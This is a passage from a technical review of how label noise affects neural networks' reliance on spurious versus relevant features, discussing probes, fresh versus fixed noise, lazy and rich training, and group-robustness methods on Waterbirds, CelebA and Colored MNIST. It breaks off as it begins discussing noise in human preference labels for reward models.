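This complicates the Waterbirds results of Ye and colleagues. Noisy training might have made the bird's features vary less while leaving them readable, which would lower a penalised probe's score. This could explain part of the fall from 95.0% to 87.6%.

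A high probe score also needs a baseline, because a probe can find features that the network did not learn from the labels. When Li and colleagues replaced every label with the object's class, the labels contained no information about the marked pixel, but a probe on the fully connected network still found the pixel with 99.65% accuracy. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026), probes likewise read the colour of clothing images from a network's activations even when colour was random and useless for the task. They did so much less accurately from *centroids*, quantities based on how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, so centroids may be a better guide to which features a network uses.

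### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured probe accuracy for both the relevant and the spurious feature across a range of noise rates. Li and colleagues and Ye and colleagues varied the noise but probed only for the true label. Izmailov and colleagues and *Complexity Matters* probed for both features, but only with clean labels.

An experiment could fill this gap with Dominoes images and networks trained from scratch, so that pretraining cannot supply the features. It would compare random flips, digits that follow the recorded label, and annotators who sometimes label by the digit, each at several noise rates. One probe would predict the photograph's class from the final activations, and another would predict the digit. Both would need clean labels, balanced groups and whitened activations, with untrained networks as a baseline. A shuffle test on the same networks would measure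 how much their predictions rely on each feature.

Randomly flipping labels also has an effect like shrinking the data set, so experiments should include networks trained on clean labels with only $(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many examples, which is 16% at a noise rate $\eta$ of 30%. Any remaining difference between these networks and those trained on noisy labels would have to come from something else, such as memorisation.

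If noise affects only the prediction, the photograph probe should stay accurate while the output depends less on the photograph as noise increases. If noise keeps the photograph out of the representation, the probe's accuracy should fall towards that of an untrained network. For random flips, the theory predicts that noise affects only the prediction when data are plentiful, but keeps the photograph out of the representation when the photograph's link with the label is too weak to detect. For digits that follow the recorded label, the theory of Ye and colleagues predicts that a narrow network will represent the photograph less well as noise increases, even with unlimited data.

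## Can label noise make a network use more features?

Most experiments with noisy labels measure how the noise harms a network, but a few have found gains. Some networks that had been trained with wrong labels used features that networks trained on clean labels ignored, and others were more accurate on new images. These gains come from two procedures that are easy to confuse.

*Fixed noise* is label error that stays in the data set throughout training. *Fresh noise* changes at every training step, so at a rate of 10%, a network trained 100 times on a photograph of a gull that is correctly labelled in the data set gets the label "waterbird" about 90 times and "landbird" about 10 times.

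Adding fresh label noise during training does not correct annotators' mistakes, which stay the same throughout training. If the gull's recorded label is wrong, a network trained with 10% fresh flips still gets that wrong label about 90% of the time.

### Pretraining on wrong labels

Vashisht and colleagues used fixed noise, but only for the first part of training. They flipped 10% of the labels, trained networks to high accuracy on the noisy labels, then restored the original labels and continued training. They compared these networks with networks trained only on clean labels.

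On slab data with four coordinates, training with label noise raised accuracy with the linear coordinate shuffled from 50.3% to 64.2%. Accuracy fell from 100% to 91.6% with the second coordinate shuffled, and from 100% to 97.1% with the third. All the networks still classified every unshuffled point correctly. The rise is better evidence than the falls that the networks used more features, because a network that had only become fragile would lose accuracy whichever coordinate was shuffled. The linear coordinate still mattered most. Shuffling it lowered accuracy by 36 points, compared with 8 for the second coordinate.

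Every coordinate of the slab data predicts the label perfectly, so none is spurious in the training set. Dominoes images allow a stricter test, because researchers can make the easy digit a less reliable predictor of the label than the harder half of the image. The table shows test accuracy after shuffling one half, first for clean training and then for noisy pretraining.

| Harder half | Digit agrees with label | Digit shuffled | Harder half shuffled |
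|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 100% | 52.5% → 53.6% | 98.3% → 88.6% |
| Clothing | 95% | 93.1% → 81.2% | 56.5% → 57.2% |
| Car or truck | 100% | 50.9% → 51.4% | 99.8% → 99.6% |
| Car or truck | 95% | 54.6% → 53.5% | 87.1% → 92.3% |

In the first row, noisy pretraining made the network rely more on the clothing, which the network trained on clean labels had almost ignored. In the second row, the network trained on clean labels already relied mainly on the clothing, and noisy pretraining increased reliance on the digit, the spurious feature. In the last row, noisy pretraining reduced reliance on the photograph of the car or truck, the relevant feature. So in both versions with an unreliable digit, noisy pretraining shifted the network's reliance in the wrong direction. With a third type of image, which had a harder pair of digits in the lower half, reliance shifted slightly in the right direction.

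The Waterbirds results look better at first. Vashisht and colleagues trained on a version in which the background always matched the bird, and tested on equal numbers of matched and mismatched images. Accuracy on mismatched images rose from 38.5% to 44.1%, while accuracy on matched images fell from 85.2% to 78.1%. Because the two test groups are the same size, these figures also show how often the predictions agreed with the bird and how often with the background. If $m$ and $u$ are the accuracies on matched and mismatched images, the agreement rates are

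$$\text{bird: } \frac{m+u}{2}, \qquad \text{background: } \frac{m+(1-u)}{2}.$$

The table also includes *label smoothing*, which mixes each label with an even split between the classes. With the mixing coefficient of 0.2 used here, the recorded class gets a probability of 0.9 and the other class 0.1.

| Training | Matched | Mismatched | Agrees with bird | Agrees with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
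| Clean labels | 85.2% | 38.5% | 61.9% | 73.4% |
| Noisy pretraining | 78.1% | 44.1% | 61.1% | 67.0% |
| Label smoothing | 84.4% | 43.5% | 64.0% | 70.5% |
| Both | 77.3% | 51.1% | 64.2% | 63.1% |

Noisy pretraining made predictions depend less on the background but no more on the bird. It gained 5.6 points on mismatched images but lost 7.1 points on matched ones, which might be acceptable to someone who cares only about the worst group. Label smoothing gained almost as much on mismatched images and lost only 0.8 points on matched ones.

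None of these networks was good at recognising birds. They were small and fully connected, with 20 units per hidden layer. Because 78% of the test images show landbirds, a program that always answered "landbird" would have beaten all of them on average. The results may be only weak evidence about the large pretrained networks that most Waterbirds studies use.

### Why might temporary errors have a lasting effect?

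Vashisht and colleagues suggest that a network needs a complicated decision boundary to fit the wrong labels, and that it stays near this boundary after the labels are corrected. Once the network fits the clean labels, gradient descent changes it little, so nothing forces it back to a simpler solution. Consistent with this explanation, different random label flips led to different boundaries on the slab data, and results varied more between runs after noisy pretraining than after clean training.

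The label-smoothing results suggest, though, that a network can learn to use more features without fitting wrong labels. On the slab data, smoothing alone raised accuracy with the linear coordinate shuffled to 75.0%, well above the 64.2% from noisy pretraining, and it involves no wrong labels. Smoothing may have this effect because it penalises overconfidence. The two classes meet at zero on the linear coordinate, so a linear function must be steep to classify the nearest points confidently, which makes its predictions for distant points overconfident. The other coordinates separate the classes by a gap, so using them could help with the points near zero. Nobody has tested this explanation, and smoothing and label noise may work through different mechanisms.

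The procedure also needs correct labels for the second stage, which an ordinary noisy data set doesn't provide. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a more common situation, in which the pretraining labels stay wrong and the network then adapts to other tasks. They corrupted up to 30% of the labels or captions in large image data sets. Noise of 5% or 10% could improve accuracy on new tasks with images similar to the training data, but even 5% noise reduced accuracy on images that differed from it.

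Chen and colleagues also examined how the networks' features varied across images. With more noise, the variation spread over more directions, and the strongest direction became weaker. They think the extra directions at first help to distinguish classes and later mostly encode the fitted noise. By this measure, noise made the networks represent more, but their features transferred less well. A count of directions cannot show whether any of them corresponds to a relevant feature.

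### How fresh flips limit memorisation

Huang and colleagues proved that fresh flips can help when the signal in the inputs is weak. Their data have the signal patch and random patch described earlier, and every recorded label is correct. The network has one trained layer of filters with a squared ReLU activation, so the larger a filter's response, the faster it grows.

Under standard training, the signal and the memorised patches both grow exponentially from small starting values. Up to constant factors, the signal's growth rate is

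$$n \cdot \text{SNR}^2$$

times that of memorisation, where $n$ is the number of examples and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio of the inputs. In the theorem this ratio is small. The network therefore fits every label by memorising the random patches before it has learned much of the signal. Its training loss approaches zero, but its test error is at least 24%.

Suppose each label flips with probability $p$ at each training step. Let $f$ be the network's output on a training example, signed so that positive values favour the clean label. An intact label pushes $f$ up with strength $1/(1+e^{f})$, and a flipped label pushes it down with strength $1/(1+e^{-f})$. At the start of training, $f$ is close to zero and both strengths are about one half, so a 10% flip rate slows memorisation by only a fifth.

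As the network memorises the example, $f$ grows, the upward pushes get weaker and the downward ones get stronger. They balance on average at

$$f = \log\frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is 2.2 for $p = 0.1$. At that point an intact label pushes with a strength of 0.1 and a flipped one with 0.9, so a single flip undoes nine correct steps. With clean labels there is no such balance, and $f$ can grow without limit.

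The flips affect the signal differently because every example contributes to learning it. With 200 examples and 10% flips, about 20 labels are wrong at any step, so the combined update towards the signal stays fairly steady. The update towards a memorised patch comes from one example and reverses whenever that label flips. Huang and colleagues proved that memorisation then fluctuates within a constant range while the signal keeps growing exponentially, until the signal determines the output on new inputs. The test error falls below $2\exp(-Cd/n^2)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $C$ a constant, although the training loss never gets close to zero.

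This works only if flips are rare enough. If every example sat exactly at the balance point, the average update to the signal would also vanish. The theorem requires $p$ to be below a constant so that the outputs stay under that point and correct labels still outweigh flipped ones. Training with fresh flips also takes more steps to reach a low test error than standard training takes to fit the training set.

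Label smoothing and fresh flips have the same average effect on the loss at each step, but Huang and colleagues point out that training can still differ because smoothing does not fluctuate. The fluctuations may restrain memorisation, because a quantity that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends up 1% lower. The signal would shrink less because the random changes to it average out over the data set.

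The experiments are consistent with the theory. Huang and colleagues trained VGG-16, an older image network, on 1,000 photographs with varying amounts of high-frequency noise added. Flipping a newly chosen 20% of the labels at each step improved test accuracy at every level of image noise, and the gain was larger when the images were noisier. They found similar gains on handwritten digits surrounded by random borders.

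In all of these studies, as in the two-stage theorem, the relevant feature competes with details that each appear in only one example. The results therefore don't show what happens when it competes with a background shared by thousands of examples.

### From lazy to rich training

Fresh noise can also affect how much a network's features change during training. In *lazy* training, the parameters hardly move from their random starting values, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, and training only changes how it weights them. In *rich* training, the parameters move far enough to change the features. Wide networks with large starting weights tend to train lazily.

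Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved that fresh label noise can move a network out of the lazy regime. Their network predicts a number from an input $x$. Hidden unit $i$ computes $w_i \cdot x$, and the output is the sum of these values weighted by $a_i$. At each step, the noise adds either $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ to the target.

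If $e$ is the error on the current example and $\lambda$ the learning rate, one step changes the two layers by

$$a_i \to a_i - \lambda e\,(w_i \cdot x), \qquad w_i \to w_i - \lambda e\, a_i x.$$

Squaring both and subtracting shows that $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 - a_i^2$ changes by

$$\lambda^2 e^2\left(a_i^2\lVert x\rVert^2 - (w_i \cdot x)^2\right).$$

In a wide network each $a_i$ is very small, so the second term in the brackets is usually larger and the first-layer weights shrink. With clean targets the shrinking stops once the network fits the data, because $e$ is then zero. Fresh noise keeps $e$ near $\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ indefinitely, so the output weights keep oscillating, and each oscillation shrinks the first-layer weights a little more.

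Zhang and colleagues define the lazy regime as the period in which no unit's weights have moved by more than $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units. With high probability, all units have left it after

$$\frac{384\sqrt{\log m}}{\sigma^2\lambda^2\sqrt{m}}$$

steps, so doubling the size of the noise cuts the time to a quarter. Once all the weights are small, the units turn towards the rule that generated the data and then grow. The proof of this second phase uses gradient descent without label noise and assumes that the weights have already become small, so the theory covers the two phases separately rather than one complete training run.

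In experiments on ordinary photographs, fresh label flips at rates of 5% to 20% improved a ResNet-18's test accuracy by about 1.5%. The networks were also *sparser*, meaning they kept more of their accuracy when the experimenters removed a given share of the parameters. Zhang and colleagues used no momentum or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and label noise might help less in training that includes them.

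### Do richer features mean more relevant ones?

Sparsity suggests that a network uses less of its input, although the terms "rich" and "feature learning" might imply that it uses more. In the theory of Zhang and colleagues, all the units end up aligned with a single direction, which is set by whatever linear rule fits the training data. If that rule includes a spurious feature, the units learn it too.

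Other research on small starting weights finds a similar narrowing. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proved that the units that matter gather around a few directions early in training, however wide the network is. For data with an XOR-like pattern, the bias towards simple features gets stronger later in training. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis of a network that was learning features, the shortcut suppressed the relevant feature.

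George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, compared lazy and rich training on Waterbirds and CelebA, using clean labels. They rescaled the output of a ResNet-18 to make its training lazier or richer. Early on, the richer networks learned the majority groups faster and were more likely to use the spurious feature, but the difference largely disappeared by the end of training.

The same study also trained networks on photographs with 15% fixed label noise. The rich network did better here because it spent longer learning the correctly labelled examples before it memorised the errors. A simple model by George and colleagues explains both results. In rich training, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its correlation with the labels, whereas in lazy training it depends only on the inputs and the starting weights. Rich training therefore favours patterns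 that many examples share, such as a background that matches 95% of the labels, over random label errors.

However, a sparse network need not rely on spurious features. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high learning rates made networks easier to compress and also increased their use of relevant features. They did not add label noise, and the relevant feature always matched the label in their data sets, so a compact rule based on that feature alone could fit every example.

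Zhang and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, drives networks from lazy to rich training. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained probes on networks that had been trained with SAM. On Waterbirds, SAM reduced the bird probe's error from 11.7% to 7.8% and the background probe's error from 21.8% to 19.7%. This is good evidence that a training method can improve the representation of both features at once. But fresh label noise may not have this effect, even though it also drives networks from lazy to rich training. Probes also measure how well a network represents a feature, not how much the network relies on it.

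The mechanism described by Huang and colleagues suggests that fresh flips would not selectively affect a shared background as they do memorised details, because the gradients that teach the network the background come from the whole data set, just like those for the bird. Any benefit would have to be indirect. If flips keep the network from memorising the minority examples, those examples continue to produce large gradients, which moved the classifier towards the relevant feature in the experiments of Bayat and colleagues.

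The closest thing to a test is label smoothing on the version of Waterbirds with 95% agreement between bird and background, which does contain minority examples. Vashisht and colleagues found that smoothing raised accuracy on mismatched images from 44.4% to 49.1% and lowered it on matched images from 84.1% to 83.4%. The networks' predictions therefore agreed with the bird more often, up from 64.3% to 66.3%, and with the background less often, down from 69.9% to 67.2%. This is the direction expected if label noise makes a network use more features, but the shift was small, the networks barely recognised birds, and label smoothing matches fresh label flips only on average.

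## How large is the effect on image benchmarks, and can it be corrected?

Random label flips lower worst-group accuracy on photographs, but estimates of the size of the drop differ widely. Qiao and Low found large drops when they fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, found small drops with the same architecture and data sets. The table shows test accuracy after standard training with clean labels and with 10% of the training labels flipped.

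| Data set | Sampling of training examples | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Equal from four groups | 86.7% → 61.4% | 91.9% → 63.6% |
| CelebA | Equal from four groups | 88.1% → 63.1% | 93.5% → 67.2% |
| Waterbirds | Equal from two environments | 81.5% → 64.6% | 90.3% → 73.5% |
| CelebA | Equal from two environments | 71.7% → 65.4% | 91.9% → 76.2% |
| Waterbirds | Unbalanced | 68.7% → 64.8% | 96.9% → 94.5% |
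| CelebA | Unbalanced | 48.7% → 47.7% | 95.2% → 92.7% |

The balanced rows are from Qiao and Low, who sampled equally from the four groups. Waterbirds on land therefore supplied a quarter of the training examples, although they make up about 1% of the data. Balanced sampling is standard training in that it minimises an average loss, but it needs a group label for every image. The two-environment versions mix the groups within each environment and so use less group information. Oh and colleagues drew examples from the whole data set without balancing.

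With clean labels, balancing the groups gave much higher worst-group accuracy, so noise could reduce it by more. At 10% noise, the two studies report similar worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (61.4% and 64.8%) but very different average accuracy (63.6% and 94.5%), so the networks must be failing in different ways.

### What does a fall in worst-group accuracy show?

Relying more on the background would lower a network's accuracy on the minority groups but leave it high on the majority groups, while getting worse at the whole task would lower it in every group. Worst-group accuracy falls in both cases, so readers also need the accuracy on the other images to distinguish them.

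In Qiao and Low's tests, average accuracy fell about as much as worst-group accuracy or more. In the two-environment version of CelebA it fell by 15.7 points, compared with 6.3 in the worst group. For Waterbirds the figures also limit how well the majority groups can have done. Half the test images of each class have a matching background, so if the average is 63.6% and no group is below 61.4%, the majority groups together scored at most

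$$2 \times 63.6 - 61.4 = 65.8\%.$$

At 25% noise, average accuracy was 50.3% and worst-group accuracy was 48.8%. The network was close to guessing in every group. If it had followed the background, it would have got nearly all the majority images right and nearly all the minority images wrong.

Qiao and Low measure memorisation by the share of wrong training labels that a network reproduces. With two classes, a network reproduces a wrong label whenever it misclassifies the image. At 10% noise, the network trained on balanced groups reproduced 33.4% of the wrong labels in Waterbirds and misclassified 36.4% of the test images. In the two-environment version, these figures were 28.3% and 26.5%. The networks were wrong about mislabelled training images roughly as often as about new images, so this measure also gives little sign that they had memorised anything.

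It is not clear why they did so badly. Part of the reason may be that Qiao and Low chose the network with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Guessing scores about 50% in every group, so this rule selects a network that guesses over one that is right about most images but scores 40% in a minority group. That would help explain why the scores at 25% noise cluster around 50%, but not why the search over training settings found nothing better.

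The networks that Oh and colleagues trained remained accurate on most images. At 30% noise, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.9%, 5.8 points lower than with clean labels, while average accuracy fell by 7.6 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.2 points and average accuracy by 9.4. The networks already relied heavily on the spurious feature when trained on clean labels, and randomly flipping labels did not widen the gap between groups.

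A different measure, calibration, provides some evidence of unequal harm. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped training labels at random and found that the percentage change in calibration error was larger for the smallest demographic group than for the largest, on several tabular data sets and one of online comments. Methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the difference. On a modified set of photographs, these methods kept the majority group's calibration stable at noise rates below 25%, but the minority group's calibration was sensitive even to low rates. However, small groups can suffer simply because they have fewer examples, and these groups were not defined by disagreement between a spurious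 feature and the label.

These benchmarks show that random label flips can lower worst-group accuracy, but not that the networks switched from relying on birds to relying on backgrounds. The best evidence of such a shift is still the tilted boundary in Qiao and Low's simulation.

### Why high loss picks out the wrong images

Label noise does much clearer damage to methods meant to help minority groups. Without group labels, the usual way to find minority examples is to train a first network, assume that it has learned the spurious feature, and look for examples with a high loss. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) collects the examples that the first network misclassifies and repeats them many times in the training data of a second network.

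Mislabelled examples have a high loss too. Suppose the first network classifies the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds purely by background. With clean labels, it misclassifies exactly the 240 minority images. With 10% random flips, its apparent errors are 216 correctly labelled minority images and about 455 mislabelled majority images, so two-thirds of the apparent errors have the wrong label. At 30% noise, the numbers are 168 and 1,366, and 89% of the apparent errors have the wrong label.

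Repeating these images can teach the second network the opposite of the right answer. Among majority images, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones once each collected image counts more than

$$\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

times. This is 9 times at a noise rate $\eta$ of 10%, but only 2.3 times at 30%. In the tests of Oh and colleagues, JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 84.6% with clean labels to 2.7% at 30% noise, and its average accuracy was 10.7%. The network was misclassifying most majority images, so in this case a very low worst-group score does not mean that it followed the background.

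Retraining only the last layer does not avoid the problem. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* tested two such methods on features from networks trained with clean labels. SELF retrains the layer on the misclassified examples with the highest losses, which are the most likely to be mislabelled when labels are noisy. RAD gives extra weight to examples that a heavily regularised classifier gets wrong. SELF failed almost completely at 10% noise, while RAD degraded more gradually.

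Jo and colleagues tested Group DRO and AFR, which weights examples by their loss when it retrains the last layer. Group DRO uses group labels, so it doesn't confuse individual mislabelled images with minority images, but it still gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for all these methods and three alternatives.

| Method | Clean | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
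|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| END (uncertainty) | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| kNN-RAD (neighbours), features from clean labels | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| kNN-RAD (neighbours), noise throughout training | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
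| POTER (optimal transport) | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

On CelebA, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% to 54.8% at 30% noise, and AFR's fell from 80.9% to 58.8%. Jo and colleagues don't report average accuracy under noise, so these networks may have got worse in every group. Group DRO did get worse in every group in Qiao and Low's balanced Waterbirds test, where it scored 47.7% in the worst group and 51.1% on average at 25% noise.

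Tuning can limit the harm from loss-based weights. On CivilComments, a text data set, AFR's worst-group accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning on a clean validation set selected settings with nearly equal weights, which in effect switched the loss weighting off.

### Uncertainty instead of loss

The loss on an example depends on its recorded label, but a network's uncertainty depends only on its output. Suppose a network gives a mislabelled landbird on land a 95% chance of being a landbird, and a correctly labelled waterbird on land a 40% chance of being a waterbird. The losses are 3.0 and 0.9, so ranking by loss puts the mislabelled image first. The entropies, which measure uncertainty, are 0.29 and 0.97 bits, so ranking by entropy puts the waterbird, the minority example, first.

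Oh and colleagues proved a version of this for a linear model with many binary features and unlimited data. The inputs the model is most uncertain about tend to have features that point away from their true class. Randomly flipped labels are no more common among these inputs than in the data as a whole, but they are more common among inputs with a high loss.

Neural networks can break this pattern by memorising wrong labels, which raises their uncertainty about mislabelled examples in the process, or by predicting from the background with such confidence that they show little uncertainty about minority images. END, the method of Oh and colleagues, therefore trains its first network with mean absolute error, a symmetric loss that discourages memorisation, and adds a penalty on overconfidence. It also averages predictions from several points in a deliberately noisy training run. END then trains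 a second network in the standard way on data in which the most uncertain examples appear several times.

On Waterbirds with 30% noise, up to 30% of the examples that END selected were from the minority groups, compared with 5% of the training set. END's worst-group accuracy hardly changed as noise increased, although its average accuracy fell from 93.4% to 85.4%. However, it scores lower than most of the other methods do with clean labels. Generalised cross-entropy, a loss function designed for noise, also kept worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stable, at 67.4% with clean labels and 66.0% at 30% noise, but by itself it did not remove the original dependence on the background.

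The same contrast appeared with naturally noisy measurements. On a data set of drug-protein binding strengths, Oh and colleagues found that repeating high-loss examples raised the worst-group error from 0.86 to 1.20, while END lowered it to 0.79.

### Correcting labels from their neighbours

Another approach is to repair the labels first and then look for minority examples. *Nearest-neighbour label spreading* replaces each recorded label with the majority vote of the $k$ training examples whose network features are most similar. If all the neighbours belong to the same true class and 30% of labels are wrong at random, a vote among 25 neighbours is wrong less than 2% of the time. RAD with repaired labels is called kNN-RAD, and at 30% noise it raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from RAD's 19.5% to 86.9%.

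That result depends on features learned from clean labels, which someone with a noisy data set would not normally have. When Jo and colleagues used noisy labels throughout training, kNN-RAD scored 68.9%. The two experiments may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that noise degrades a network's features enough that it matters whether they were learned from clean or noisy labels.

### Weighting examples by their effect on a trusted set

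A small set of images with trusted labels and group labels gives a more direct test of which training examples help. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use such a set to choose the training weights rather than to train the classifier. They keep the features fixed and retrain the last layer, then estimate how the loss on the trusted set would change if training example $i$ had slightly more weight:

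$$-\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which accounts for how far the last layer would move. If the result is positive, the example makes the trusted loss worse, so the procedure lowers its weight. The procedure repeats this, focusing mostly on the groups with the highest error. A mislabelled image pulls the last layer away from the correct answer for similar images, so its weight should usually fall, while the weight of a correctly labelled minority image should rise.

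Adebayo and colleagues used the same kind of estimate to search for harmful labels. They flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels and ranked examples by their influence on a group's calibration error. Their ranking was 10–40% better than loss-only methods at identifying examples that would improve the group's results.

POTER, the method of Jo and colleagues, compares images instead of losses. It starts from *optimal transport*, the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another, where moving weight between two images costs the squared distance between their features. For each recorded class, POTER computes the cost of turning the training images into a set of reference images with trusted labels. It then measures how much this cost would rise if training image $i$ had a little more weight. If that sensitivity is $f_i$, the image gets a training weight proportional to

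$$e^{-f_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.

Suppose the reference for images labelled "waterbird" is a set of waterbirds on land. A waterbird at sea has the wrong background and a mislabelled landbird in a forest is the wrong bird, so both are far from the reference and get little weight. Transport also accounts for crowding, because many similar training images must share the same few reference images. When Jo and colleagues replaced transport with simple distances to the nearest reference images, worst-group accuracy with clean labels fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

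POTER's robustness comes partly from information that the other methods don't use in the same way. Its standard reference set for Waterbirds has 599 minority images from the validation data, more than twice as many as the training set contains. However, POTER still reached 89.8% with about 60 reference images and clean training labels, and 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were flipped. Its features come from a network that was pretrained on ImageNet and not trained on the noisy labels. Ye and colleagues showed with frozen features that such a network can already recognise the birds, so Waterbirds may be an unusually easy dataset for correcting label noise.

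### Errors concentrated in the minority groups

Uniform noise is also the easiest kind for most of these methods, because most labels in every group stay correct. Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two minority groups of Waterbirds, which makes the recorded labels match the background more often. The table gives worst-group accuracy by the share of labels flipped in those groups.

| Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
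|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN-RAD | 88.1% | 77.5% | 72.6% | 52.9% | 17.9% | 7.5% |
| POTER | 90.0% | 89.0% | 86.4% | 84.8% | 82.4% | 78.3% |

At the highest rate, about 144 labels are wrong, or 3% of the training set. Uniform noise at 3% would barely affect a vote among neighbours, but here the neighbours of a waterbird on land are likely to be other waterbirds on land, most of them mislabelled, and landbirds on land, whose labels are correct. Most of these neighbours are therefore labelled "landbird", so the correction turns the remaining correct labels of waterbirds on land into wrong ones. On CelebA, where only blond men had wrong labels, kNN-RAD fell less, from 79.4% to 63.7%, and POTER from 90.6% to 84.8%.

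POTER can still do well when most of a group's labels are wrong, because its reference set contains correct labels for that group. A modest number of carefully checked minority-group images would also help when annotators label images by their background.

### Why invariant risk minimisation won on Colored MNIST

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses several training environments instead of group labels or a trusted set. In practice it adds a penalty to the loss of each environment. Multiply all the network's outputs by a scale factor $w$, and let $R_e(w)$ be the resulting loss in environment $e$. The method minimises

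$$\sum_e R_e(1) + \lambda \left(\frac{dR_e}{dw}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

The penalty is zero only if making the network slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any environment.

Qiao and Low argue that this penalty also resists memorisation. They consider an environment with one example and compare the gradient with that of standard training. Let $f$ be the output in favour of the recorded label and $p = 1/(1+e^{-f})$ the probability that the network gives it. The penalty multiplies the standard gradient by a coefficient that simplifies to

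$$1 - 2\lambda f(1-p)(1-fp).$$

With $\lambda = 100$, the coefficient is negative when $p$ is between just over 50% and about 78%. In that range, training pushes the output away from the recorded label, up to 25 times as strongly as standard training would push towards it. An example therefore tends to stay near even odds. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by most of the data can get past this barrier. If $\lambda$ is below about 3.8, the coefficient is never negative.

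The argument is weaker for an environment with many examples, because the penalty depends on their average. The penalty holds back examples with small outputs only while greater confidence would reduce the environment's overall loss. If the average confidence is already right, the penalty does not stop the network from fitting another wrong label.

A second method, V-REx, penalises differences between the environments' losses. When one environment's loss is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ below the average, training pushes that loss up instead of down. This can undo the memorisation of examples in one environment, unless the losses fall equally in all environments.

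On Colored MNIST with 25% label noise, IRM reached 73.2% accuracy in the test environment, compared with 57.8% for V-REx, 48.3% for Group DRO and 39.5% for standard training. IRM's network reproduced 26.8% of the wrong labels, while the standard network reproduced 74.5%. After four times as much training, Group DRO had also fitted most of the wrong labels, but IRM and V-REx still had not.

Resistance to memorisation could explain IRM's result, but so could rejecting colour, as its designers intended. Shape is equally reliable in both training environments, so one level of confidence suits both. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so the best outputs based on colour are 1.39 and 2.20, and a network that uses colour cannot avoid the penalty. Rejecting colour would by itself make a network reproduce fewer wrong labels, since colour matches most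 of them. IRM's score is close to the 75% that shape allows, which suggests that it succeeded mainly by rejecting colour.

The result at 10% noise is more compatible with the memorisation argument. Colour is not the better predictor at that noise level, yet IRM scored 86.5% and standard training 77.8%. With clean labels, both methods scored about 97%.

### Why the advantage disappeared on photographs

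IRM had no such lead with pretrained networks. In the two-environment version of Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was slightly below that of standard training, at 78.5% with clean labels and 63.3% with 10% noise. V-REx was two points better than standard training with 10% noise, but three points worse with clean labels. On PACS, which tests whether a network trained on some styles of picture can recognise objects in another, standard training scored 74.5% and IRM scored 71.0% with 25% noise. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and has no invariance penalty, scored 75.2%.

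Qiao and Low think that pretraining and data augmentation reduce how much training a network needs, so training ends before the network memorises much. The error rates on test images support this explanation, since they leave little memorisation for IRM to prevent. IRM also needs training environments that differ. Colour's agreement with the label differs by ten percentage points between the two training environments in Colored MNIST. Based on the group counts, the background's agreement with the label differs by about three points in Waterbirds, and the share of blond men differs by less than one point in CelebA. Gender, the spurious feature in CelebA, may also be harder to recognise in a portrait than hair colour, in which case the network would not tend to learn it first.

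The noise also differed in kind from that in Colored MNIST, where it makes the spurious feature the better predictor. The flips in Waterbirds and CelebA were random, so they never had this effect. A fairer test of IRM on photographs would use environments in which the background agrees with the recorded labels at clearly different rates, and would flip labels as Ye and colleagues did, so that the noise leaves those rates unchanged.

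## What kind of noise do human preference labels contain?

Some of the disagreement in human preference data is error, but some is information needed to train the reward model. Reasonable people can prefer different chatbot answers, so the correct label for a pair of answers is less clear than for a photograph of a bird, which has a correct label even if nobody knows it. The clean label for a pair is whichever answer is better by the standard chosen for the reward model to learn.

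### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they think is better. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number, gives each response a score $r$. The *Bradley–Terry model* converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

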